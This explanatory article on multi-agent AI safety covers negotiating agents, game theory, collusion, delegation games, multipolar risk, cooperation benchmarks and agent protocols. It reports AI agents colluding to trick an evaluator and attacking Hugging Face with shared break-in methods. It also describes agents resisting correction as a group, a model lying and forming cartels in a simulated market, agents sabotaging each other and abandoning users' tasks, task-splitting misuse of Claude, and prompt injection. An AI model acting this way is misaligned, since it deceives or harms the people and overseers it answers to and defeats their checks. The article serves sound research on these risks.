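# Safety when many AI systems interact: communication, transparency and interpretability between agents with different owners

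## Many agents, many owners, and who can see what

Multi-agent safety is the branch of AI safety that studies what happens when several AI systems interact. Most AI safety researchers study one system at a time and ask whether it does what its developer or user wants. That question is incomplete when the systems belong to different people, because nobody has authority over all of them. Much then depends on what the systems can tell each other and who can look inside each one.

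Suppose a hotel group assigns the purchase of 10,000 bed sheets to an AI system that runs on one company's language model (a neural network that reads and writes text). A textile mill uses a system that runs on a rival company's model to handle its sales. The hotel group has told its system to pay at most $14 a sheet, and the mill has told its system to accept no less than $9. The two systems trade messages for an afternoon and agree on $11.50 a sheet, with delivery in March and payment within thirty days. Nobody at either firm reads the messages until the negotiation is over.

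The example is invented but close to current practice. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart already uses negotiating systems from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and language models increasingly bargain with each other as both sides delegate. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which both buyers and sellers delegated. Anthropic, an AI developer, gave 69 of its employees a system each, based on its model Claude, to buy and sell their belongings in an office market. The systems posted listings and haggled in ordinary English, with no human sign-off. In the run whose deals were carried out, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

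### Agents and the people they act for

Here, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal or owner. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the words in much the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and concede that the line between an agent and a mere AI system is not always clear. The hotel group is a principal. The company that trained the model underlying the group's agent is the developer, not a principal, and may have no interest in the hotel group's goals.

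The number of owners matters more here than the number of agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is cheap to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances. The hotel group might run forty copies of its purchasing agent, one for linen, one for soap and so on, and two of them might order the same sheets. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to coordinate their actions. It can be expensive, but the hotel group can read every log and rewrite every instruction. It can't do either with the mill's agent, whose goal partly conflicts with that of the hotel group's agent.

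Agents that run on the same model can have different owners. Every agent in Anthropic's market was a Claude model, but each acted for a different employee, so there was one developer and 69 principals. In other cases, one firm rents models from several developers. An agent's owner determines whose interests it is supposed to serve, while having the same developer may make it easier for two agents to predict each other, whoever they work for.

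At the scale of the whole world, people describe the same difference with the terms unipolar and multipolar, from international relations. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual source for applying them to AI. His earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls the unipolar extreme a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able among other things to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In a multipolar future, several independent actors hold advanced AI and none controls the rest. Some writers count the AI systems instead of the actors who hold them. For instance, *the polarity problem draft* calls a future unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes it. The two counts can differ, since a single world government could hold a million obedient copies of one model.

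Courts can enforce agreements between the hotel group and the mill, which is one reason their agents can do business. Two states, or two firms too powerful for any court, would not have that protection. Their agents would need another reason to rely on each other, and most proposals for providing one involve letting each side see more of the other.

### Messages, visibility and the reading of internals

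Discussions of this subject often confuse three ideas. Communication is what agents tell each other, including offers, promises, threats and lies. Transparency is how much an observer can learn about an agent's workings or future behaviour. Interpretability is a family of methods that use a model's internal states to infer what it represents or computes. These methods chiefly use activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it processes an input.

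An agent can communicate a great deal and still be opaque. If the hotel's agent writes that $10 is its final offer, the mill's agent learns very little about the hotel's ceiling. Agents can also be transparent without communicating. Two agents that run on the same model might forecast each other's choices fairly well before either sends a message. Interpretability is one way to achieve transparency, as are reading source code, examining logs and testing the agent many times. It helps only those who have access to the model's internals. A developer might use a probe (a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations) to check whether its model is bluffing, but the other party in the negotiation would learn nothing from the check.

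Transparency comes in degrees. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat full transparency as each program receiving the other's exact code, which they regard as a strong assumption. They argue that more often an agent can question its counterpart without seeing its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), or knows little more than that both come from the same company or model family.

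Any claim about transparency also depends on who the system is transparent to. For the hotel's agent, the four possibilities are roughly as follows, assuming the hotel group rents its model over the internet, as most firms would.

| Observer | What it has access to | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner (the hotel group) | The instructions, including the $14 ceiling; the record of messages; any reasoning the agent writes out | The model's weights and activations |
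| The other agent (the mill's) | The messages and offers that reach it, as they arrive | The ceiling, the instructions and the written reasoning |
| The other owner (the mill) | Its own agent's record of the same messages, usually afterwards; the hotel group's reputation for paying | Everything its agent lacks |
| An outside overseer (a court, a regulator, an auditor, or a developer that monitors use) | Whatever law or contract entitles it to, perhaps both sides' records | Often the internals of at least one model |

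The developer can read the activations of its own model, which the hotel group cannot, but it cannot see inside the rival model on the mill's side. In the opening case, no single party can read the internals of both agents.

Experiments tend to hide this difficulty. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) simulates a market close to the hotel's situation, in which a buyer agent and a seller agent exchange free text and structured contract proposals. The product description is public, but each side's preferences are hidden from the other. The talks end when both agree to an identical contract, when they run out of rounds, or when a proposal breaks a constraint, for example by leaving one party with a loss. But whoever runs such a simulation sets both sides' preferences and can read both sides' records, an advantage that real overseers rarely start with.

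Evidence from Anthropic's market suggests that even owners may have a poor view of how well their own agents perform. The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times. The participants then reviewed their results from all four runs without knowing which model had acted for them. They rated the fairness of the deals on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had each model once in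 the mixed runs, 11 preferred the bundle that Haiku got them.

This was a pilot among volunteers from one company, with small sums at stake, so the exact figures shouldn't be given much weight. Still, these owners saw the outcomes and could not tell that their agent had been outplayed. A deal bad enough to lose money would presumably show up in the owner's accounts, but one that was merely worse than it could have been would not. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports tests in which the most basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, while the flagship models accepted none.

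More visibility can also hurt the party being observed. The hotel group would like the mill's agent to be able to confirm that the group pays its bills on time, but not to see the $14 ceiling, since the mill could then hold out for $13.99. A method that exposes one of these facts about the hotel group's agent may well expose the other.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The mill cares whether the hotel's agent can prove that it will pay because either side could quietly cheat after signing. The mill could send thinner cloth that looks right on arrival, and the hotel group could invent complaints and hold back part of the payment. Suppose that neither breach is worth taking to court, and that each side must choose whether to honour the deal before it knows what the other has done.

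Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Honouring the deal is cooperation and cheating is defection. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, and with the hotel's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

| | Mill cooperates | Mill defects |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Hotel defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the mill cooperates, the hotel gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If the mill defects, the hotel gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the mill does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same holds for the mill, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. They do worse because each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 but lowers the other's by 3.

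Mutual defection is also the only equilibrium of this game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. When both sides defect, each gets 0, and a side that switches to cooperation drops to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either side could defect and go from 2 to 3. Repeated dealings can change this. A hotel group that buys sheets every spring has a reason to keep its supplier, and the game has cooperative equilibria when the players repeat it indefinitely. Agents that meet only once lack this incentive to cooperate.

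In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language-model agents negotiate contracts and then carry them out over several steps. The agents frequently broke contracts for extra profit, even contracts that were easy to satisfy.

The hotel has a reason to cooperate only if the mill's agent can learn something about what the hotel's agent will do. Let *p* be the chance that the mill cooperates if the hotel is going to cooperate, and *q* the chance that it cooperates if the hotel is going to defect. The hotel's expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, from cooperating and 3*q* from defecting, so cooperating is better for the hotel when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. If the mill's agent can learn nothing about what the hotel's agent will do, *p* and *q* are equal and the hotel should defect, however likely the mill is to cooperate.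 If the mill's agent can detect an intention to cheat and defects in response, *p* may exceed *q* by enough to make cooperating the better choice.

### When cooperation is the problem

So far cooperation has been the good outcome, because the hotel and the mill both gain and nobody else loses. That changes if the hotel group doubts its purchasing agent and sets a second agent to check the contracts, with a reward for either agent that reports misconduct by the other. Suppose both have committed some misconduct. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other agent, or report, which counts as defecting. The payoffs can be the same as before: 2 each if both stay silent, 3 for a lone informer, and 0 each if both report. The hotel group now wants the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell, where each agent reports the other.

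Collusion is cooperation between agents that serves their own aims and goes against the people or rules they answer to. Hammond and colleagues note that no universal definition exists. The word usually implies secrecy and a victim, as when firms fix prices at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues use it more broadly for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, partly because it is hard to ascribe intent to a simple pricing algorithm. The definition here includes rules because agents can collude without acting against their owners. If the agents of two rival mills keep the price of sheets high, they break the rules of the market, even though their owners may be pleased.

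The second arrangement matters as much as the first for AI safety, because many schemes for keeping advanced systems in check depend on agents not cooperating. In debate, for example, two models argue against each other so that a judge can spot the flaws in both arguments. In other schemes, one model reviews another's work. If the two models collude, the check fails, perhaps without any outward sign.

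Duclaux and colleagues point to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents of 2026, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. All of these agents were OpenAI's own, so collusion does not require several owners. Duclaux and colleagues find the behaviour puzzling because it appeared irrational for each individual agent. It is less puzzling if the agents put some value on the group's success, in which case they were not playing a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in such a game represent what the players want, which overseers of AI agents often do not know.

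Where the dilemma does apply, *p* − *q* must exceed one third both for two agents to keep a contract and for two agents to keep a secret from their owner. In Duclaux and colleagues' own simulations, more transparency between the programs generally led to more cooperation. They treat this as a warning, because cooperation represents collusion in their set-up.

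## Whether well-behaved agents add up to a safe system

An agent that breaks its contracts or covers up another agent's misconduct seems badly made, so a simple remedy might be to make each agent well behaved and let the group take care of itself. If every agent did what its principal wanted, told the truth and let others check its intentions, there might be little left to study in multi-agent safety.

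Soto (2024), in *The need for multi-agent experiments*, divides the arrival of AI agents in society into two steps. People first put agents with certain properties into certain positions, and the agents then interact with each other and with everyone else. Soto answers those he calls multi-agent skeptics, who defend studying only the first step. Their most common argument, he says, is that one system will pass some threshold, improve itself far beyond all others and gain nearly complete control, in which case only that system's properties matter. They also argue that even in a world of many comparable systems, the best way to improve how agents treat each other may be to make each one honest or transparent, or at least to learn how.

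Soto agrees that this is the natural thing to try first, but doubts that it is enough. His personal estimate is a 65% chance that sufficiently intelligent agents, each aligned with its principal, would not automatically solve catastrophic conflict. The prisoner's dilemma is a more solid reason for the same doubt.

### Two obedient agents

Suppose the hotel group and the mill face their prisoner's dilemma with agents that are perfectly obedient and make no mistakes. Each principal tells its agent to get the highest payoff it can. Cheating gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both agents cheat, and each principal gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if neither had cheated.

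The hotel group could read every line of its agent's log and find no error or disobedience. It also couldn't fix the problem by changing its own agent, because an agent that paid in full would have left the hotel with −1.

Honesty would have helped if it included keeping promises, because an agent that cannot break its word can offer to pay on condition that the mill's agent makes a matching promise. Telling the truth about one's intentions is not enough, since two truthful agents can tell each other that they are about to cheat and neither has a reason to change its mind. Transparency helps if the mill's agent reacts to what it sees.

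So the skeptics are partly right. Some properties of individual agents solve the dilemma by letting each agent's choice depend on the other's, but an agent can be entirely loyal without having them. A principal might even object to these properties, since an agent that always keeps its word will sometimes do so against the principal's interests.

### Control and cooperation as separate problems

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) turns this observation into a general theory. In a delegation game, each principal hands all its decisions to one agent. Every combination of the agents' actions gives a payoff to each agent and a possibly different payoff to each principal. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. There is a control problem if a car ignores its passenger's preference for sea views, and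 a cooperation problem if both cars serve their passengers faithfully but end up in the same traffic jam.

Sourbut and colleagues split both problems into alignment (whether the parties want similar things) and capability (how good they are at getting what they want). This gives four measures, each with a maximum of 1. The right-hand column applies them to the obedient agents above.

| Measure | What it captures | Hotel and mill |
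|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, from 0 for opposite to 1 for identical | 1 for both |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to the best payoff it could get, given what the others do | 1 for both |
| Collective alignment | How similar each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff | About 0.11 |
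| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint outcome the agents close | 0 |

Doubling all of an agent's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, does not change what it prefers. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from each set of payoffs and divide by its overall size before measuring how far apart two sets are. Individual alignment is 1 minus half that distance. The 0.11 in the table uses the distance measure from their experiments.

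The obedient agents score perfectly on both individual measures, yet the average payoff to their principals falls from 2 to 0. That loss is half of the range from −1, where both principals get their worst result, to 3, the average if both could get their best. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be almost the whole range. Suppose mutual cooperation gave each principal 2.99 and mutual cheating gave each −0.99, with the other payoffs unchanged. Cheating would still be better by 0.01 whatever the other side did, so both agents would cheat, and their principals would lose 99.5% of the range.

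Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss. The limit is a sum, with one term for misalignment between agents and principals, one for the agents' individual mistakes, one for their failure to cooperate, and a remainder. If the agents are perfectly aligned and competent and the remainder is zero, the theorem reduces to

loss ≤ *r* × (1 − collective capability) × (*w*\* − *w*₀)

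where *w*\* is the highest average payoff the agents could reach, *w*₀ is their average payoff at the worst equilibrium, and *r* converts the agents' units of payoff into the principals'. For the hotel and the mill the limit is 1 × (1 − 0) × (2 − 0) = 2, which is exactly what the principals lose on average. Better alignment between agent and principal does nothing to this term. Sourbut and colleagues also prove that the four measures are independent, in the sense that one can fix any three and still find a game in which the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1.

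The remainder exists because agents can cooperate perfectly and still give the principals unequal weight. If the mill's agent drives a harder bargain than the mill's stake in the deal justifies, the result may be efficient (nobody could do better without someone else doing worse) and still fall short of the highest total. Making the agents' goals more alike does not guarantee a good result either. In one family of games in the paper, collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1, yet the principals lose nearly everything in the only equilibrium.

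All of this shows that such games exist, but not how common they are. In Sourbut and colleagues' simulations of random games with about ten possible outcomes, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. They attribute alignment's larger effect to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Larger games with more ways to go wrong could easily give different results.

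Alignment was fairly easy to estimate from observed play, but capability was much harder, because observing agents that only ever act alone gives no information about how well they would act together. Most safety tests today observe agents acting alone.

### What a test of one agent misses

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and whether the agents are supposed to cooperate. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate. Agents whose goals differ but overlap can come into conflict. Agents can also collude when they are supposed to compete or check each other.

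Hammond and colleagues studied miscoordination in a small driving experiment. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, following an American convention, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian one. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The experimenters chose conventions that were bound to clash, so the failure rate itself means little. But the training would presumably have improved each copy's score on a test of its own country's rules. Hammond and colleagues expect this sort of failure to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other.

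Hammond and colleagues are less hopeful about conflict, which comes from the agents' goals themselves and which greater capability may make worse. They use the word broadly, for any outcome that could be improved for some party without making anyone else worse off, so the broken contract between hotel and mill counts as well as a war. One of their examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. A test with one assistant would show a satisfied user, because the restaurants fill up with empty reservations only when everyone has such an assistant. They also cite experiments by Piatti and colleagues, who had groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of fifteen models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

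Collusion is the hardest of the three to find by testing one agent, because an agent tested alone has no other agent to collude with. A model that reviews another model's code might catch every bug that testers planted in a file, but this would not show whether it is lenient with a live partner that can be lenient in return.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failures:

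- Information asymmetries. The mill can't tell a real price ceiling from a bluff, so a sale that would suit both sides may fall through.
- Network effects. A small change in one agent, or in who deals with whom, can change the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures. If firms keep whichever agents earn the most, ruthless agents may spread without anyone having asked for ruthlessness.
- Destabilising dynamics. Agents that keep adapting to each other can get into feedback loops. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 is one of the report's cases.
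- Commitment and trust. Agents may be unable to make a believable promise, or may bind themselves to a threat and be unable to withdraw it.
- Emergent agency. Harmless components can have a goal or an ability in combination that none of them has alone.
- Multi-agent security. More agents mean more ways in for an attacker, including attacks by groups of agents.

The results of a test before release can also go out of date. Akbir, in a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines an almost aligned agent working alongside a more successful agent with worse habits, for instance one that produces more energy but damages the environment. The first agent copies what works, which slightly shifts its idea of acceptable behaviour and makes it more willing to copy other habits. Both may end up badly misaligned, although nobody has retrained either. This is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible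 because language models pick up behaviour from the text they are given.

### Competition with nobody at fault

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, took the argument furthest in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In its main story, companies adopt software to assist their managers, then let it replace the managers because the most automated firms close deals faster and earn more. These firms come to trade mostly with each other, in a network Critch calls the production web. By the time people realise that the network is using up resources they need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to shut it down.

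In the story, a firm that slowed down would lose its customers to competitors, and replacing any particular agent would leave the outcome much the same. Nobody has to build a rebellious machine for this to happen. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, and thinks researchers should study such processes directly.

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the story does contain an alignment failure. He argued that people whose AI systems were really trying to help them, and were as capable as anyone else's, would hear about the danger in time to act. A firm that ruins the farmland also harms its own shareholders, so in his view a system that runs the firm that way can't be fully aligned with them.

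Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". A system that maximises profit because its board told it to is obeying the board, whatever happens to the farmland. But suppose the shareholders do have perfectly loyal advisers, and there are 100 automated firms. Each firm can build a plant that earns its shareholders 1 unit and does 0.02 units of damage to the shareholders of every firm, including its own. Building therefore gains a firm's shareholders 0.98 units, whatever the other firms do. If all 100 firms build, each firm's shareholders earn 1 unit, suffer 2 units of damage and end up with a net loss of 1. Good advice would let them foresee this, but each firm would still do better by building.

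So Christiano's reply seems to need advisers that are loyal and can also arrange an agreement among the firms and get them to keep it. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, that ability is collective capability, not alignment. Christiano has a point that well-advised shareholders would at least look for such an agreement. Whether they would find one in time probably depends on how many firms there are and whether each can see what the others are building.

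### One dominant system or several

Critch's story is also an argument for a unipolar world. A single actor with no rivals to fight or race could leave the farmland alone. It would also have no equal with whom the dilemmas in this section could arise.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in their draft on the polarity problem, tentatively take the opposite view and favor a world with many superintelligences over a world with one. Suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one, there is a 90% chance that it won't share them. If there are many, about 10% of them will. They think people have a better chance of surviving with this minority of powerful advocates. They also hope that humans could hold some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do.

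They concede that the comparison depends on how often the systems would fight. Humanity could be a casualty of a long war between superintelligences, even aligned ones. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on one system might be safer than having several.

Another weak point in their argument is that the figure of 10% of the population relies on the law of large numbers, which requires the draws to be at least roughly independent. Developers use similar methods and data, so their systems may well succeed or fail together. At the extreme, there would be a 10% chance that all of the systems are aligned and a 90% chance that none are. Humanity would then face the same odds as in the unipolar world, plus the risk of war. The case for many systems is therefore stronger if different developers build them in different ways.

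The choice between a unipolar and a multipolar world may not be open for long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first superintelligence that tries to disable all later ones. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the second system arrives and prepares a defence. If the second system arrives months later, and attacks and defences take days to prepare, their illustrative figures make a unipolar outcome at least 92% likely. Those inputs are guesses, and they assume that the first system wants to attack. The model still suggests that a multipolar world needs several developers close behind the leader, which is also when they are most tempted to race.

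### How current models play a single round

Researchers have put real models in the position of the two hypothetical obedient agents. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round social dilemmas, whether or not they reason at length before answering. It also cites earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. In its tests, contracts and third-party mediators were the most effective at restoring cooperation.

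Other studies from 2026 give more mixed results, although they mostly have models play many rounds. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model playing the prisoner's dilemma either never cooperated or cooperated far more than people, who typically do so 20% to 50% of the time. *The Memory Curse* (2026) includes tests in which open models answered without reasoning first and saw varying amounts of information about earlier rounds. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time, even when they saw no history. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 87% with no history to 25% with 80 rounds of it.

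*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 25 models from seven developers. In repeated games, the rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. Over successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash series.

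In Affonso's data, the last of ten rounds comes closest to one-shot play, because nobody can punish a defection after the game has ended. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and in none in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of its games in the final round, perhaps because nine rounds of history had set a pattern. Affonso can't rule out that models that cooperate in the last round fail to reason backwards from the end of the game.

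In the study that tested it directly, recent models usually appear to defect in one-shot interactions, but this does not appear to hold for every model and prompt. If an owner switches to a newer model, its agent may treat business partners quite differently.

When the payoffs in these games represent what the principal wants and the other player can't respond, defecting is obedient rather than bad behaviour, and a model that cooperates out of habit gives away some of its principal's payoff. The games are also very simple. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that cooperation could fail catastrophically even among aligned agents, but argues that toy experiments with current models are not robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. It recommends studying particular properties of agents instead, including some that appear only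 when agents interact.

### Groups compared with their members

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Some loss was expected in the groups because, although the agents could talk freely, they had to pool what the single agent already knew. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

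Groups can also do better than their members. Anthropic had 45 agents search fifteen software projects for security flaws, with a shared forum where they could coordinate. Working as a group, agents based on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. The group used about four times as much computation (measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes) and could look in more places. In the parts of the code that both methods covered, they used similar amounts of computation per flaw. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the group found many that the separate agents missed.

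On safety, Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in an August 2026 post, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that groups often lack the good properties of their members. He cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model on its own.

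His clearest real case dates from 2025, when the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for an espionage campaign. The hackers had one agent break the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave the pieces to other agents. No agent received an obviously harmful request, so testing how well each agent refuses such requests would have missed the problem.

It is harder to tell how much the group added to the misconduct when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and they used break-in methods that others had shared. Anderson concludes that the group probably made its members behave worse, but he notes that an agent was unlikely to come across the others' message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these tests and used models with weaker refusals, which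 may account for some of the misconduct.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and asserts that nobody can predict multi-agent dynamics from safety tests of single agents, which seems too strong. Anthropic found that copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the same name for their branch of a software project. So if one agent does something foolish in a test, many copies would probably do it at once, though the test can't show what happens when they all do. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million.

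Improving one property of an agent can also make the group worse. According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it to resist manipulation by hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model, which Anthropic trained without that material and without some business-specific training.

The experiment closest to the two obedient agents is one that Anthropic describes as a turf war. Three copies of the same model worked on one piece of software for four hours, each trying to carry out a legitimate instruction to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Every model tested soon assumed that somebody was obstructing its work on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts, running scripts that shut down competing programs, and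 disguising their own code as a rival's.

How the conflict ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. In most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked out the others or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force. Agents made truces when they worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They often left each other written apologies, removed the sabotage and asked for a human to decide. In several episodes, however, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves with a speed contest between the languages. The losers accepted the result and gave up the task their user had assigned them, so these truces depended on agents disobeying their users.

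## How agents find, identify and address one another

The agents in Anthropic's turf war fought partly because none of them knew who else was working on the software or on whose behalf. An agent that buys from another company needs to know which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent represents before it spends money.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that improving individual agents won't be enough. They also call for agent infrastructure, meaning external technical systems and shared protocols that shape how agents deal with each other and with everyone else. Training an agent is like teaching someone to drive, while agent infrastructure is like traffic lights and speed cameras.

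Part of this infrastructure already exists as protocols, agreed rules for how programs exchange messages. The hotel group and the mill would probably use two of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as the hotel group's stock records. Agent2Agent (A2A), which came from Google, connects an agent to other agents. The project that maintains MCP reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A reached version 1.0 only in March 2026, and specification.website's *A2A agent cards* describes its adoption as early but accelerating.

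### Finding the mill and checking who it is

Under A2A, the mill publishes an agent card, a structured file that lists its agent's name, provider and skills, and the addresses where it receives messages. The hotel's agent reads the card to learn whether the mill's agent can handle the order and how to reach it. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the hotel's agent uses the first connection on the mill's list that it supports, and gives up if it supports none.

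So far the hotel's agent has confirmed only that somebody has put a file online. The card may advertise bulk cotton sheets within six weeks even if the mill has no cotton.

The mill can add a digital signature, a code it computes with a secret key and others can check with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the mill's secret key signed the card and nobody has altered it since. But a fraudster could register a company with a similar name and sign its card with an equally valid signature. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, warns against treating a card as a decision to let an agent in. Whoever runs the hotel's agent still has to choose which cards to trust and limit which outside agents it can reach. A signed card also doesn't prove which model is running behind the address.

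The mill also has to identify the hotel's agent, and the identity given in a request doesn't prove who sent it. Since July 2026, every MCP request has carried the identity of the program that sent it. In Model Context Protocol's example, this is the name "my-app" and the version "1.0", which any other program could copy. A2A has a similar weakness when several companies share one platform. Google Cloud's reference for agent cards includes a tenant ID, which indicates whose account a request concerns. Lin advises operators to tie each tenant ID to a caller whose credentials they have checked. Otherwise, a caller might reach another company's account by entering its ID.

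Even if the mill could identify the hotel group with certainty, it would not know whether the group will pay, because dishonest buyers can prove who they are too. Identification helps if the mill can look up how the group treated earlier suppliers, or if the group expects later suppliers to look up how it treated the mill.

### Permission to buy

Even if the hotel group is who it claims to be, it may not have allowed its agent to spend $115,000 on 10,000 sheets at $11.50 each. Online services often handle permission through an authorisation server, which issues a credential after the account holder logs in and approves certain uses. The July version of MCP tightened the rules. If the server includes its name in a response, the agent's software must check the name before going further, and it can't reuse one server's credential at another. The Agentic AI Foundation expects this to reduce the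 risk of one system accepting another's credential.

MCP requests now also carry the name of the tool in a header, which is separate from the body of the message. A company can set up a gateway (a checkpoint for its traffic) that reads the header and blocks requests for certain tools. The hotel group could let its agent look up prices but block it from placing orders, even if another agent had persuaded it to place one.

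A tool can also stop halfway and ask the user to confirm. The database company Supabase plans to have its tools do this before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data. The hotel group could require a manager's approval for any order above $10,000. But if the requests come too often, the manager will probably start approving them without reading them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in the cybersecurity division of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this consent exhaustion.

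A valid credential proves that the hotel group let its agent order goods, but not that the group wanted these goods at this price. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov raises the same concern about agents that pass every login check although nobody has verified their specific intent. The agent may have misunderstood its instructions or followed instructions that a stranger hid in a message or web page, an attack called prompt injection.

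### Messages, payment and records

Once the agents are connected, they exchange text, files or structured data. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a standard that lets independent and possibly opaque systems work together without access to each other's internals. The hotel group can therefore negotiate without revealing its $14 ceiling, but the protocol gives neither side a way to see whether the other is bluffing.

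Suppose the mill's agent signs a message saying it has 10,000 sheets in stock. The signature shows who sent the message, but the mill may have no sheets at all. The signature does make it harder for the mill to deny later that it made the claim, which may be enough to deter a supplier from lying if it has to answer to a court.

Existing law does not fit payments by AI agents neatly. At a conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. On the same panel, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove objected that cards are not strongly tied to an identity. There is also a body of law on delegation, but it was written for human representatives such as estate agents. A bank transfer of $115,000 may fall outside the card rules. The bank's confirmation would prove that the money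 moved from one account to another, but not that anyone at the hotel group approved the price or that the sheets will arrive.

Finally, each firm keeps a log. A good one shows which credentials an agent used, what it sent and when, but not why. If the agent can edit the log, the log is no more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did.

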